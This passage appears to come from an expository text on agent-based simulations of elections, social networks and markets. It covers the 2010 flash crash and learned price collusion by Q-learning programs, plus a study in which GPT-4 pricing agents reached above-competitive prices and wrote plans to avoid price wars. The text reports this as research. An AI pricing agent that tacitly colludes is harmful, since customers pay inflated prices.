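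Language models can also reimplement a simulation from its published description, which makes coding errors easier to find. Reimplementation would not have exposed the biased mutation in the Santa Fe market, because the mutation probabilities were part of the published description. A better test for that kind of error is to run the market with conditions that can't help any trader and check that they don't spread.

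Extra processors help much less when a simulation takes many periods to settle, because each period depends on the one before. If a simulated market needs 150,000 periods to level off, a thousand machines can run a thousand such markets at once, but each market will still take almost as long to reach period 150,000.

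## Political networks: checking a simulation against evidence

A simulation can be free of errors and still bear little resemblance to the system it is meant to represent. Politics is a good subject for learning to check this, because polls, votes and posts supply plenty of data, while experiments are rare, since nobody can rerun an election with one party's strategy changed.

### Fitting is easier than predicting

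*Calibration* means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches data. Suppose a party polls 30%, 33% and 36% in three successive months. A model in which the party gains three points a month fits perfectly, but so does one in which its support goes from 30% to 36% and back every four months. For the fourth month, the first model predicts 39% and the second 33%. A poll of 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about three points, so the fourth poll will probably show which model is wrong, provided nobody used it to choose the parameters. Predicting such *held-out* data is a much harder test than fitting. A useful prediction should also beat a simple benchmark, such as assuming that support won't change from last month.

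Many modellers never fit their models to numerical data and check only that a model reproduces a broad pattern, such as parties converging on the centre or citizens splitting into two camps. Reproducing the pattern is weak evidence for the model if many other models produce it too.

### Parties that follow the polls

In the standard theory of elections, two parties know what voters want and choose the best possible platform. *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1992) instead models parties that see only polls and search for better platforms by trial and error. The parties' platforms still converged, and three different search algorithms gave similar results. When there were many issues, however, a challenger sometimes couldn't beat a well-placed incumbent. *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1993) describes the challenger as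 searching a landscape shaped by the voters' preferences and the rival's platform. This suggests that a challenger can fail because it accepts only improvements, and so gets stuck on a platform that no small change improves, even when a very different platform would do better.

The parties converge under all three algorithms, so convergence doesn't depend on how clever they are. For the same reason, someone who sees two real parties converge can't tell from that which algorithm they use, if any.

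Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, extended the approach to several parties with simple rules. The chapter *A Baseline ABM of Party Competition* describes the basic loop:

1. Every voter supports the party with the closest position.
2. Every party sees its support and changes its position according to its rule.
3. Go back to step 1.

| Rule | What the party does in step 2 |
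|---|---|
| Sticker | Stays where it is |
| Aggregator | Moves to the average position of its current supporters |
| Hunter | Repeats its last move if that move raised its support, and otherwise moves in a random direction |
| Predator | Moves towards the largest party |

For example, suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, with one party at 20 and another at 70. Voters below 45 support the first party. If both parties are Aggregators, the first moves to 22.5 and the second to 72.5, and they settle at 25 and 75. If both are Hunters that take turns and check the polls after each of their own moves, each gains votes by moving towards the other, and they end up near 50. If the first party is a Hunter and the second an Aggregator, the Hunter gains votes with every step to the right, while the Aggregator follows its remaining supporters further right. By the time the Hunter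 reaches 50, the Aggregator is at about 83 and has a third of the vote.

The result also depends on whether the parties move simultaneously. If two Hunters step towards each other at the same moment, the boundary stays at 45 and neither party's support changes. Each Hunter then counts its move as a failure, although either would have gained support if the other had stayed still.

Laver also applied the rules to a real party system, using a published series of opinion polls. Such a comparison needs care because four rules can be assigned to five parties in 1,024 ways, even before anyone adjusts a starting position or step size, and some of these assignments may fit a single series by luck. Choosing the assignment from the first half of the series and predicting the second half would be more convincing. A model that predicts more kinds of outcome is also easier to prove wrong. In Modeling Commons'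 *Party competition Ch7*, parties die when their support falls too low, so an analyst can also compare the number of surviving parties with the real number.

### When rivals share the centre

Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, studied competition for an audience, which could consist of voters, customers or followers. Each of N rivals chooses a position x, and its pull on a person at position b is

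exp(−(x − b)²/(2σ²))

The *reach* σ measures how far a rival's appeal extends. People at each position divide among the rivals in proportion to the rivals' pulls. Lovett and Fu prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all rivals share a position, which is the audience's average position. Rivals who adjust gradually return to it after a small disturbance if

σ > σ_B √((N − 2)/(N − 1))

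where σ_B is the standard deviation of the audience's positions. If that is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold is 0 for two rivals, 14.1 for three, 16.3 for four and nearly 20 for very many. Three parties with a reach of 15 would therefore stay together in the centre, but the arrival of a fourth would split them.

The number of parties matters because a party with a smaller share of the vote has less to lose. Suppose a party steps to the right, which doubles its pull on people there relative to its rivals' and halves it on the left. With two parties in total, its share rises from 50% to 67% on the right and falls from 50% to 33% on the left, so the gain equals the loss. With three, its share rises from 33% to 50% on the right and falls only to 20% on the left, so the gain is larger than the loss. Moving away from the centre also slightly weakens a party's pull overall, and the threshold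 is the point where this effect cancels the net gain.

Below the threshold, the behaviour depends on the reach. With three rivals and a two-peaked audience on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold was 0.189. Lovett and Fu tried 10,000 random starting points at each of several values of the reach. At 0.25, all runs ended with the rivals in the centre, and at 0.18 all ended with them in three separate positions. At 0.125, 97% of runs never settled, because the rivals kept chasing each other. At 0.05, two rivals always shared one peak and the third occupied the other alone.

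Q-learners who saw only their own position and payoff showed the same sequence, though they split at a reach of about 0.169 instead of 0.188. For an audience built from real job advertisements, the formula gave a threshold of 0.43. Simulations were consistent with this, as a thousand simulated job seekers formed one cluster at a reach of 0.45 and several at 0.24. Because the job seekers were simulated, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real job seekers, let alone parties, behave this way.

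*Replicating Electoral Success* uses a different learning rule, in which candidates copy the positions of past winners, and this moves the dividing line. With voters spread evenly, symmetric groups of candidates converge to the centre when each election has two, three or four candidates, but not when it has five or more. Both models predict that two rivals will meet in the centre, so evidence from two-party systems can't distinguish the two models. Elections with three or four candidates could, if someone could measure the candidates' reach.

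### Citizens who learn from approval

These models keep voters' opinions fixed. Geyer and Mellacher (2024) point out that almost all models of this kind do so. In their own model, voters influence each other while parties adapt. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) describes a model without parties, in which citizens learn which opinion earns approval.

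There are two opinions, +1 and −1, and each agent keeps an estimate Q of how well each is received. One step works as follows:

1. Choose a random agent and one of its neighbours.
2. The agent expresses the opinion with the higher Q, or the other one with probability 0.1.
3. The payoff r is 1 if the neighbour favours the same opinion and −1 if not.
4. For the opinion o that the agent expressed, new Q(o) = 0.95 Q(o) + 0.05 r.

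This is a simple form of Q-learning with α = 0.05 and a fixed exploration rate in place of softmax. If an agent's neighbours all favour +1, its estimates eventually approach 1 and −1, the strongest possible conviction, even if the neighbours are barely convinced themselves. This is because the agent learns what they favour but not how strongly.

Two camps can last even if a chain of acquaintances connects everybody. They can do so if each camp is *cohesive*, meaning that every member has at least half of its links inside the camp. An agent with two neighbours in its own camp and one in the other gets an average payoff of 1/3 for its camp's opinion and −1/3 for the opposite one, so it has no reason to switch. In simulations, two camps often formed when agents were linked only to others nearby, which creates communities. When links were completely random, all agents eventually agreed whenever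 the network was connected.

Approval alone can therefore produce polarisation, but Banisch and Olbrich review several other mechanisms that do too. People might move away from opinions they dislike, exchange arguments mostly with people who already agree, examine unwelcome evidence more critically, or become harder to persuade each time they meet someone of the same opinion. A survey that finds two camps supports all of these explanations about equally.

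Researchers can try to separate the mechanisms by testing their assumptions directly. For example, an experiment by Károly Takács and colleagues found no sign that people move away from opinions very different from their own. Researchers can also look for a change that has opposite effects in different models. Adding links between distant groups deepens the division if people reject very different opinions, but tends to produce agreement if people learn from approval.

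### A vote that depends on who sees whom

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), predicted the results of new experiments. They recruited 2,520 people online for a game with two parties of 12 players each. For 240 seconds, players could change their voting intentions while watching a poll of six other players. If a party ended with more than 60% of the vote, each of its members received a payoff of 2 and each member of the other party received 0.5. If neither party did, nobody received anything, so players had a reason to give way if their side seemed to be losing.

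The network determines whose intentions appear in each player's poll. Every player appears in six polls, so both parties have the same total influence, but one can use it more efficiently. Suppose all 12 yellow players and six of the purple players have polls showing four yellow and two purple players, while the other six purple players see only purple. Then 18 of the 24 players see yellow winning, because purple wastes much of its influence on players who already support it.

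Stewart and colleagues measure this advantage with the *influence gap*. If a player's own party has the majority in their poll, the player's score is that party's share of the poll. If the other party has the majority, the score is the negative of the other party's share, and an even split scores zero. The influence gap is the difference between the two parties' average scores. In the example, every yellow player scores 0.67. Half the purple players score −0.67 and half score 1, an average of 0.17, so the gap is 0.5 in yellow's favour.

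Stewart and colleagues model a player with six parameters. These are the probabilities that the player supports their own party when the poll shows it winning, losing or in deadlock, with separate values for early and late in the game. The researchers estimated the parameters from games in which every poll was evenly split, then used them without refitting to predict outcomes in four other conditions, some of which included bots that always supported their own party.

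| Condition | Favoured party's vote: predicted | Observed | Games with a winner: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even polls (used for fitting) | 50% | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| Influence gap of 0.5 | 60% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Bots placed to help one party | 56% | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see themselves | 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% |
| Bots placed to help both parties | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

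(Where neither party has an advantage, the vote share is that of the yellow party.)

These predictions are impressive. Assuming that every condition would resemble the first would have meant predicting a winner in about 55% of games, which is far too high for the other three. The model overestimated the tilt by three points, though, in both conditions where one party had an advantage. With bots on one side, the favoured party gained votes, but the experiment didn't establish that it won more often.

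The evidence is much weaker outside the laboratory. Stewart and colleagues used records of who co-sponsored whose bills to measure influence in eight European parliamentary chambers, and found significant differences between governing and other parties in six of them. They say these differences are large enough to shift votes by more than ten points in their model. But the records show only the layout of the network, and legislators may co-sponsor a bill because they already agree.

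A surprising minority victory would not be enough to identify this mechanism either. In *How a minority can win* (2021), communities in the network let the smaller side win by affecting who votes. In *When Networks Mislead* (2025), clusters of partisans exaggerate in their own side's favour, and the exaggeration grows as it passes through the network.

### Language models as citizens

In richer simulations, language models can act as citizens who read and write posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network of 500 users, each a language model playing a person described in an American election survey. At each step, a random user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow somebody. Users saw five posts from accounts they followed and five from strangers, chosen mostly for popularity. The researchers ran the network five times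 for 10,000 steps, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Only about 8% of follows crossed political lines. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of the followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with an average correlation of 0.11, though it was only 0.01 in one run. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, in forms probably more extreme than a real company would accept.

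| Feed | Followers of the most popular user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gain influence |
| Popular posts shown less | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
| Empathetic and well-reasoned posts first | 168 | About 13% of links cross political lines, and partisan users lose influence |
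| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Users follow and repost more |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

They conclude that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, in which reposts determine whom people discover and follow, and that recommendation algorithms are not needed to produce them. For political separation this fits their results, since it survived all six reforms. It fits less well for inequality. Half of the original feed was itself a simple recommendation algorithm that favoured popular posts, and replacing it with a feed in order of time reduced the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. (The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has nearly all of them.)

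Larooij and Törnberg aimed to reproduce broad patterns rather than match exact data, and they call their findings a starting point. Much simpler models also produce these patterns. Banisch and Olbrich's agents form two camps without using language, and a rule that popular users attract more followers is enough to make follower counts unequal.

Learners in most simulations start with no knowledge. Language models start with assumptions about social behaviour from their training, as Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. A model trained on thousands of articles about American polarisation may therefore reproduce that polarisation whatever the design of the network. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad results with two other language models, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation but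 doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Experiments on real feeds

Some researchers have changed what real people see on social media. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook to show users less from like-minded sources, and concluded that such sources were common but not polarising. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that re-ranking posts hostile to political opponents changed people's feelings about the other side. The first result resembles the simulation, where more posts from the other side changed little. The second also loosely agrees with the simulation, because it suggests that the kind of content matters more than which side it comes from.

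The comparison is limited because the experiments measured people's attitudes, while the simulation measured who followed whom. Experiments on feeds also usually change what only some users see, so they can miss effects that appear only when the whole network adapts, which is what the simulation was built to study.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct numerical comparison. In its simulation, 13,835 users, again played by GPT-4o-mini, saw a feed of 40 real posts at each of 20 steps and could like, comment, repost or follow.

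| Change to the feed | Responses to news per step | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

The human benchmark was a 2024 experiment in which Yu and colleagues raised the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations by 12.0 percentage points. The share of news among the videos those people watched rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point of extra exposure. The corresponding figures for the simulated users were 1.33 with two extra posts and 1.11 with four.

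This apparently close agreement is less impressive when compared with random behaviour. Users who responded to posts at random would score exactly 1, because news would make up the same share of their responses as of their feed. With four extra posts, the simulated users' score was closer to 1 than to the score of real people.

No comparable human experiment supports the most striking result, the effect of putting news near the top. In the unchanged feed, 70% of responses went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the language model received all 40 posts as one long text. Li and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may reflect how language models process long texts.

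Their users also don't influence each other, because following an account doesn't change what anyone sees later. The comparison with humans therefore doesn't test network effects. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation has a working network but no such comparison.

### How far to trust simulated people

Experiments on simulated people are cheap, hurt nobody, and let researchers test changes that no company would allow. There is also some evidence that the simulations are realistic. Li and colleagues cite one project in which language models reproduced 76% of a set of findings from marketing experiments, and another in which the models' answers were distributed much like those in large surveys.

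On the other side, they cite studies in which simulated people varied less than real ones and gave different results when researchers repeated the test. Doubts remained in 2026, when Zeng and colleagues called such agents "recognizably unhuman" and Münker and colleagues advised against trusting them to imitate social media users without first measuring their realism.

Too little variety is a particular problem for studying networks, because the reactions of similar agents, like those of copies of one program, add up instead of partly cancelling. A model could therefore predict the average person's answers well and still exaggerate how strongly a population swings. More capable models won't necessarily solve this, because better reasoning doesn't make a program more like a typical voter.

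Language models are also hard to test on held-out data, because a published experiment may have been part of their training. Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which researchers record the simulation's predictions before running the human experiment. This would suit their finding that simulated users responded about 50% more often to the same news when it appeared under a celebrity's name. Users who clicked at random would show no such difference, and no comparable human experiment exists yet.

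## Trading and pricing algorithms: telling learned collusion from instability

An exchange's computers record every order and trade, so researchers can study markets in far more detail than elections or social media. Markets of adaptive agents can fail in two opposite ways. One is instability, where traders all sell at once and prices collapse without any bad news. The other is *learned collusion*, where sellers stop undercutting each other and prices stay high without any agreement.

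A price chart can't identify instability or collusion, because shares also fall on bad news and prices are also high when costs are high. To judge whether instability caused a crash, an analyst can compare how much some traders wanted to sell with how much the others were willing to hold, and check whether the price recovered without new information. To test for collusion, a researcher can run a forced-deviation test by making one seller cut its price and watching whether the others punish the cut and then return to the high price.

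### Minute by minute on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the *E-mini*, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released in September 2010. Two papers, both called *The Flash Crash*, add details from trading records. One is by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and the other is by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

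| Eastern time, afternoon | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | On an already volatile day, a fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| Next few minutes | Fast traders, other dealers and long-term buyers take the contracts. Arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| About 2:42 | The price starts to drop steeply and loses nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
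| Just before 2:45:28 | The fastest traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Buying orders shrink to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
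| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares have recovered |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. According to an earlier draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes, which left the price about 1% higher than at 2:32. Some individual shares moved far more. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

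According to the records, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought while the price was falling. The *intermediaries*, traders who buy and sell all day but hold little at any time, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them on that day or the three days before, so the gap was more than five times what they would hold. Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who move in and out of positions more slowly, many of whom were probably selling shares at the same time to hedge. These traders would buy only at a lower price, and the price recovered once enough buyers had arrived.

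### Fixed rules and changed behaviour

The fund's program followed a fixed rule, aiming to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It reacted to how much others traded but not to how badly its own sales were going, so it was not learning by the definition used here.

A rule like this can feed itself, because its own sales are part of the volume. Suppose all other trading amounts to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the minute. Total volume V then settles where V = B + 0.09(1 + k)V, which gives

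V = B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

If nobody passes the contracts on, V is 10% above B. If each contract changes hands four more times, V is 1.8 times B. With more than about ten extra trades per contract, volume would grow without limit. In the draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, the fastest traders tended to reverse their trades after 10 to 20 seconds, which would allow roughly four extra trades per contract each minute if they sold mainly to each other. On this rough calculation, the rule could nearly double volume but couldn't by itself make it grow without limit. Actual volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so other traders must have contributed a good deal.

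Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour during the crash. They defined intermediaries as accounts that had held small positions relative to their trading on the three previous days, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On normal days, high-frequency traders bought when the price was rising, while market makers bought when it was falling. During the crash, the high-frequency traders' pattern stayed much the same, but the market makers' changed. So the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed, seem to have traded as usual, which in those conditions meant selling into a market with hardly any buyers.

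The unchanged statistical pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test for the fall uses about 800 seconds of data, and failing to find a change doesn't prove there was none. Even if their pattern stayed the same, the high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. In the three days before it, they accounted for 34% of the purchases that took up existing offers, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts before the price rose a step. They were quick to take the last orders at the old price, both when prices rose and when they fell. The 2014 draft concluded that they had contributed to the crash without causing it, while the published version makes the narrower claim that their pattern did not change. Nobody outside the regulator is likely to check either claim, because the account data are confidential.

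Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a share falls to a set price, are also fixed rules. Many small investors had placed them, and they pushed some shares down further after the E-mini had begun to recover. The safeguard that halted trading was a fixed rule too. Researchers have never seen the code of the programs involved, so they don't know whether any of them was learning.

### Where explanations still differ

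The fund company, Waddell & Reed, denied that its selling was disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's volume. That figure is correct, but volume is the wrong comparison because it counts a contract again every time it changes hands. The sellers needed somebody to keep the contracts, and the intermediaries would keep fewer than 6,000.

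In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of *spoofing*, or placing large orders without intending to trade. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC said in its complaint that his orders had "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim against the full list of waiting orders. Sarao's sell orders were priced far from the market, where imbalances between buy and sell orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the fund's sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain the crash, though they couldn't rule out that some program watched distant orders and withdrew because of them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish that his orders caused the crash.

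Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, reached the public feed later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label the trades as late, and the recovery began soon afterwards. The delays may have made traders withdraw because they no longer trusted the prices they saw, but the rush of trading may equally have caused the delays. The five-second halt happened at almost the same time as the labelling started, so it is hard to say which of the two brought buyers back.

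Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer another explanation. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices equal across exchanges, so a seller on one exchange can draw on buyers everywhere. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers. In an account for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers report that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive.

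In each of these explanations, sellers far outnumbered willing buyers, but the explanations differ on why the buyers were missing. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund's program, so the dispute may never be settled. The diagnosis of instability doesn't depend on the answer, because prices fell and recovered within 36 minutes without any news that could explain the movement, and the selling far exceeded the intermediaries' capacity.

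### Programs that learn not to undercut

Learned collusion is harder to see than instability because nothing dramatic happens. The standard experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its programs are very simple by 2026 standards, but much of the later debate is about this experiment.

In the basic version, two sellers repeatedly set prices for similar products, and each uses Q-learning. Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' prices from the last round. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states s and, with 15 prices to consider in each, 3,375 estimates for each program to learn. After every round it updates one of them:

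new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (profit + γ × highest Q in the next state)

The second part in brackets lets a program learn that a price cut today can be followed by low profits tomorrow. The programs choose prices almost at random at first and experiment less over time.

To score the results, Calvano and colleagues compare profits with two benchmarks:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

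Competitive profit is what each seller earns in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is its share if both set prices to maximise their joint profit. A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the basic market, competitive profit is about 0.223 and monopoly profit about 0.337, so a seller that earns 0.32 has a profit gain of about 0.85. Two sellers typically reached profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9 without exchanging messages.

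High profits alone don't show how the programs keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices gradually returned to the old level. This punishment generally cost the first seller more than its price cut had earned. Calvano and colleagues found such collusion even when the sellers had different costs or demand, when there were more than two sellers, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

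### What the forced cut can distinguish

Suppose two petrol stations can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 6 a day, and if both charge the low price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it earns 7 and the other earns 1.

Two different pairs of programs could both charge the high price every day. In the first pair, each program charges the high price if both stations charged the same price yesterday and otherwise charges the low one. In the second pair, each program always charges the high price because it wrongly estimates that the low one earns less. On day one, a researcher forces one station to charge the low price.

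| Day | Punishing pair | Forced station earns | Mistaken pair | Forced station earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, high | 7 | low, high | 7 |
| 2 | low, low | 4 | high, high | 6 |
| 3 | high, high | 6 | high, high | 6 |
| Total | | 17 | | 19 |

Without the cut, the station would have earned 18 over the three days. With the cut, it earns less than that against the punishing program and more against the mistaken one. With a discount factor γ, the punishment deters a cut if 7 + 4γ is less than 6 + 6γ, which means γ must be above ½.

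Both pairs return to the high price, so the return alone doesn't prove collusion. A pair is colluding if the rival punishes the price cut and the punishment makes the cut unprofitable.

A mistaken belief can easily survive a forced cut. Suppose the programs in the second pair are Q-learners without memory of past prices, with α = 0.1, and have stopped experimenting. One of them last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, so its estimates are 6 for high and 4 for low. The forced cut earns 7, which raises the estimate for low to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3. This is still below 6, so the program returns to the high price. It would take eleven forced cuts, with gaps long enough for the rival's estimates to recover, to raise the estimate above 6 and make the program undercut without being forced. Repeating the test can therefore end high prices that rest on a mistaken belief, but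 if the programs punish cuts, it only confirms that cutting is unprofitable.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the programs learn far too slowly to matter. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. In 2022 Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

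Defenders reply that some sellers change prices every few seconds, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. Work by Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn casts doubt on the second reply. When they matched trained programs with new rivals, collusion broke down and returned only after further learning in the new market. The programs had apparently learned to collude with one particular partner, so a company that trains its program in a simulation would need rivals whose programs had learned compatible strategies.

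Calvano and colleagues' sellers also set their prices simultaneously, and we saw in the two-road game that simultaneous moves can create behaviour that disappears when agents take turns. The high prices don't seem to depend on this, because Timo Klein's Q-learners set prices alternately and still learned to charge more than the competitive price.

What each program learns from a round matters more. In the original experiment, a seller updates only its estimate for the price it charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to or near competitive levels when programs also used information about demand to update their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. These two ways of learning correspond to δ = 0 and δ = 1, respectively, in experience-weighted learning. A seller that calculates what a lower price would have earned won't overlook a profitable cut for long.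 So two companies could both truthfully say they use reinforcement learning, even if one raises prices much more than the other.

The most serious objection is that programs may charge high prices just because they stopped experimenting too early, like the mistaken petrol stations. This does happen, as Calvano and colleagues found when they later studied cases in which prices stayed high although the market's design made true collusion impossible. They traced the difference partly to how much and in what way the programs explored. They defend their original experiment by pointing to the forced price cut, since a program that is merely mistaken has no reason to punish a competitor for cutting its price. That defence seems right for the runs in which punishment appeared, but it doesn't support the many simulations that report only high prices. Customers pay high prices in both cases while they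 last, but a single competitor that experiments more could end the mistaken kind.

### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their price changes and pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Stations with rising margins might have been more likely to adopt the software, so to reduce this bias the researchers used adoption by the rest of the brand to predict each station's adoption.

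In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted and rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. The delay suggests that the programs, or the people who set them, needed time to learn. But the study did not force a price cut to see how the programs would respond, and it had no access to their code. Software that matched every cut within minutes would also make undercutting pointless, without learning anything. The study is therefore good evidence that widespread adoption weakened competition, but only indirect evidence that the programs learned to punish price cuts.

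The objection about slow learning is much weaker for language models, because they don't start from a table of empty estimates. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pricing agents based on GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how high prices went, even though no version mentioned collusion. The agents also wrote down plans, some of which gave avoiding price wars as an aim.

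Such plans help an investigator but don't prove what drives the prices, so the forced cut is still worth doing. The experiment was also a simulation, and its model was already far behind the best ones by 2026. It shows that pricing agents can reach high prices quickly, but gives little evidence of how often current ones would.

### Traders who hold back

Traders in a financial market collude by holding back their orders rather than by setting a price. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth 10 more than its price, and each unit either buys raises the price by 1. If they buy x and y units, the first earns x(10 − x − y). In equilibrium, each buys 3.33 units and earns 11.1. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy 2.5 units and earn 12.5. The price would then rise by 5 instead of 6.7, so it would reflect less of what they know.

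In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a richer market of this kind. It also contains *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value; other investors, who don't use information about that value; and a market maker, who sets the price. The speculators are Q-learners that remember only the last period's share value and price. Without communicating, they earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two separate mechanisms behind these profits.

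The first is a *price-trigger strategy*. Speculators can see the price but not each other's orders. In the example, a cartel member could earn 14.1 instead of 12.5 by secretly buying 3.75 units, and the price would then rise by 6.25 instead of 5. If noise traders move the price by at most 0.5 either way, a rise above 5.5 means somebody has bought too much. The speculators can respond by trading aggressively for a while, which costs them all money. If noise traders can move the price by 5, a rise of 6.25 could be due to noise alone, so the threat of punishment fails.

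Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators can sustain this strategy only if, in addition to low noise, prices are fairly inefficient, meaning that they don't closely follow the share's true value. Speculators need the price to respond to informed orders clearly enough to reveal a cheat, but not so much that they can't make a profit. This isn't possible when the market maker prices shares efficiently. In the simulations, the Q-learners developed price triggers under the same conditions as the theory predicts. Large price deviations were followed by a burst of aggressive trading, which is equivalent to the punishment after a forced price cut.

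Under these conditions, collusion is stronger when there are fewer speculators, when they care more about the future and when there is less noise. As it gets stronger, prices contain less information, mispricing grows and the market becomes less liquid, so other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price. Speculators need informative prices to watch each other, but by holding back they make prices less informative.

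The second mechanism is a learning bias that arises when there is a lot of noise. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 9, and the speculator's estimates are correct. Noise then adds or subtracts 20. With α = 0.1, a bad result of −10 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The program switches to cautious trading and, if it no longer explores, never corrects this underestimate. A good result of 30 raises the estimate to 12, but the program keeps trading aggressively, so later results bring the estimate back down. If noise added or subtracted only 0.5, the estimate could never fall below 9.5, so the program wouldn't switch to cautious trading.

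When all the speculators make this mistake, they all earn more, because their aggressive trading had been reducing one another's profits. This mechanism involves no punishment. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". He reports that profits were collusive at low and high levels of noise but not in between.

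Price triggers and the learning bias have similar effects on liquidity and prices, but different weaknesses. Dou and colleagues note that the bias produces high profits only if the speculators use equally naive algorithms. A trader who explored more would presumably discover that aggressive trading pays. Better algorithms might therefore remove the bias, but would probably make price triggers easier to learn. Monoculture is also a direct concern, because a flaw that many traders share can have the same effect as an agreement. As with the biased mutation in the Santa Fe market, a technical detail of the learning rule affects the whole market.

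### Speculators who plan ahead

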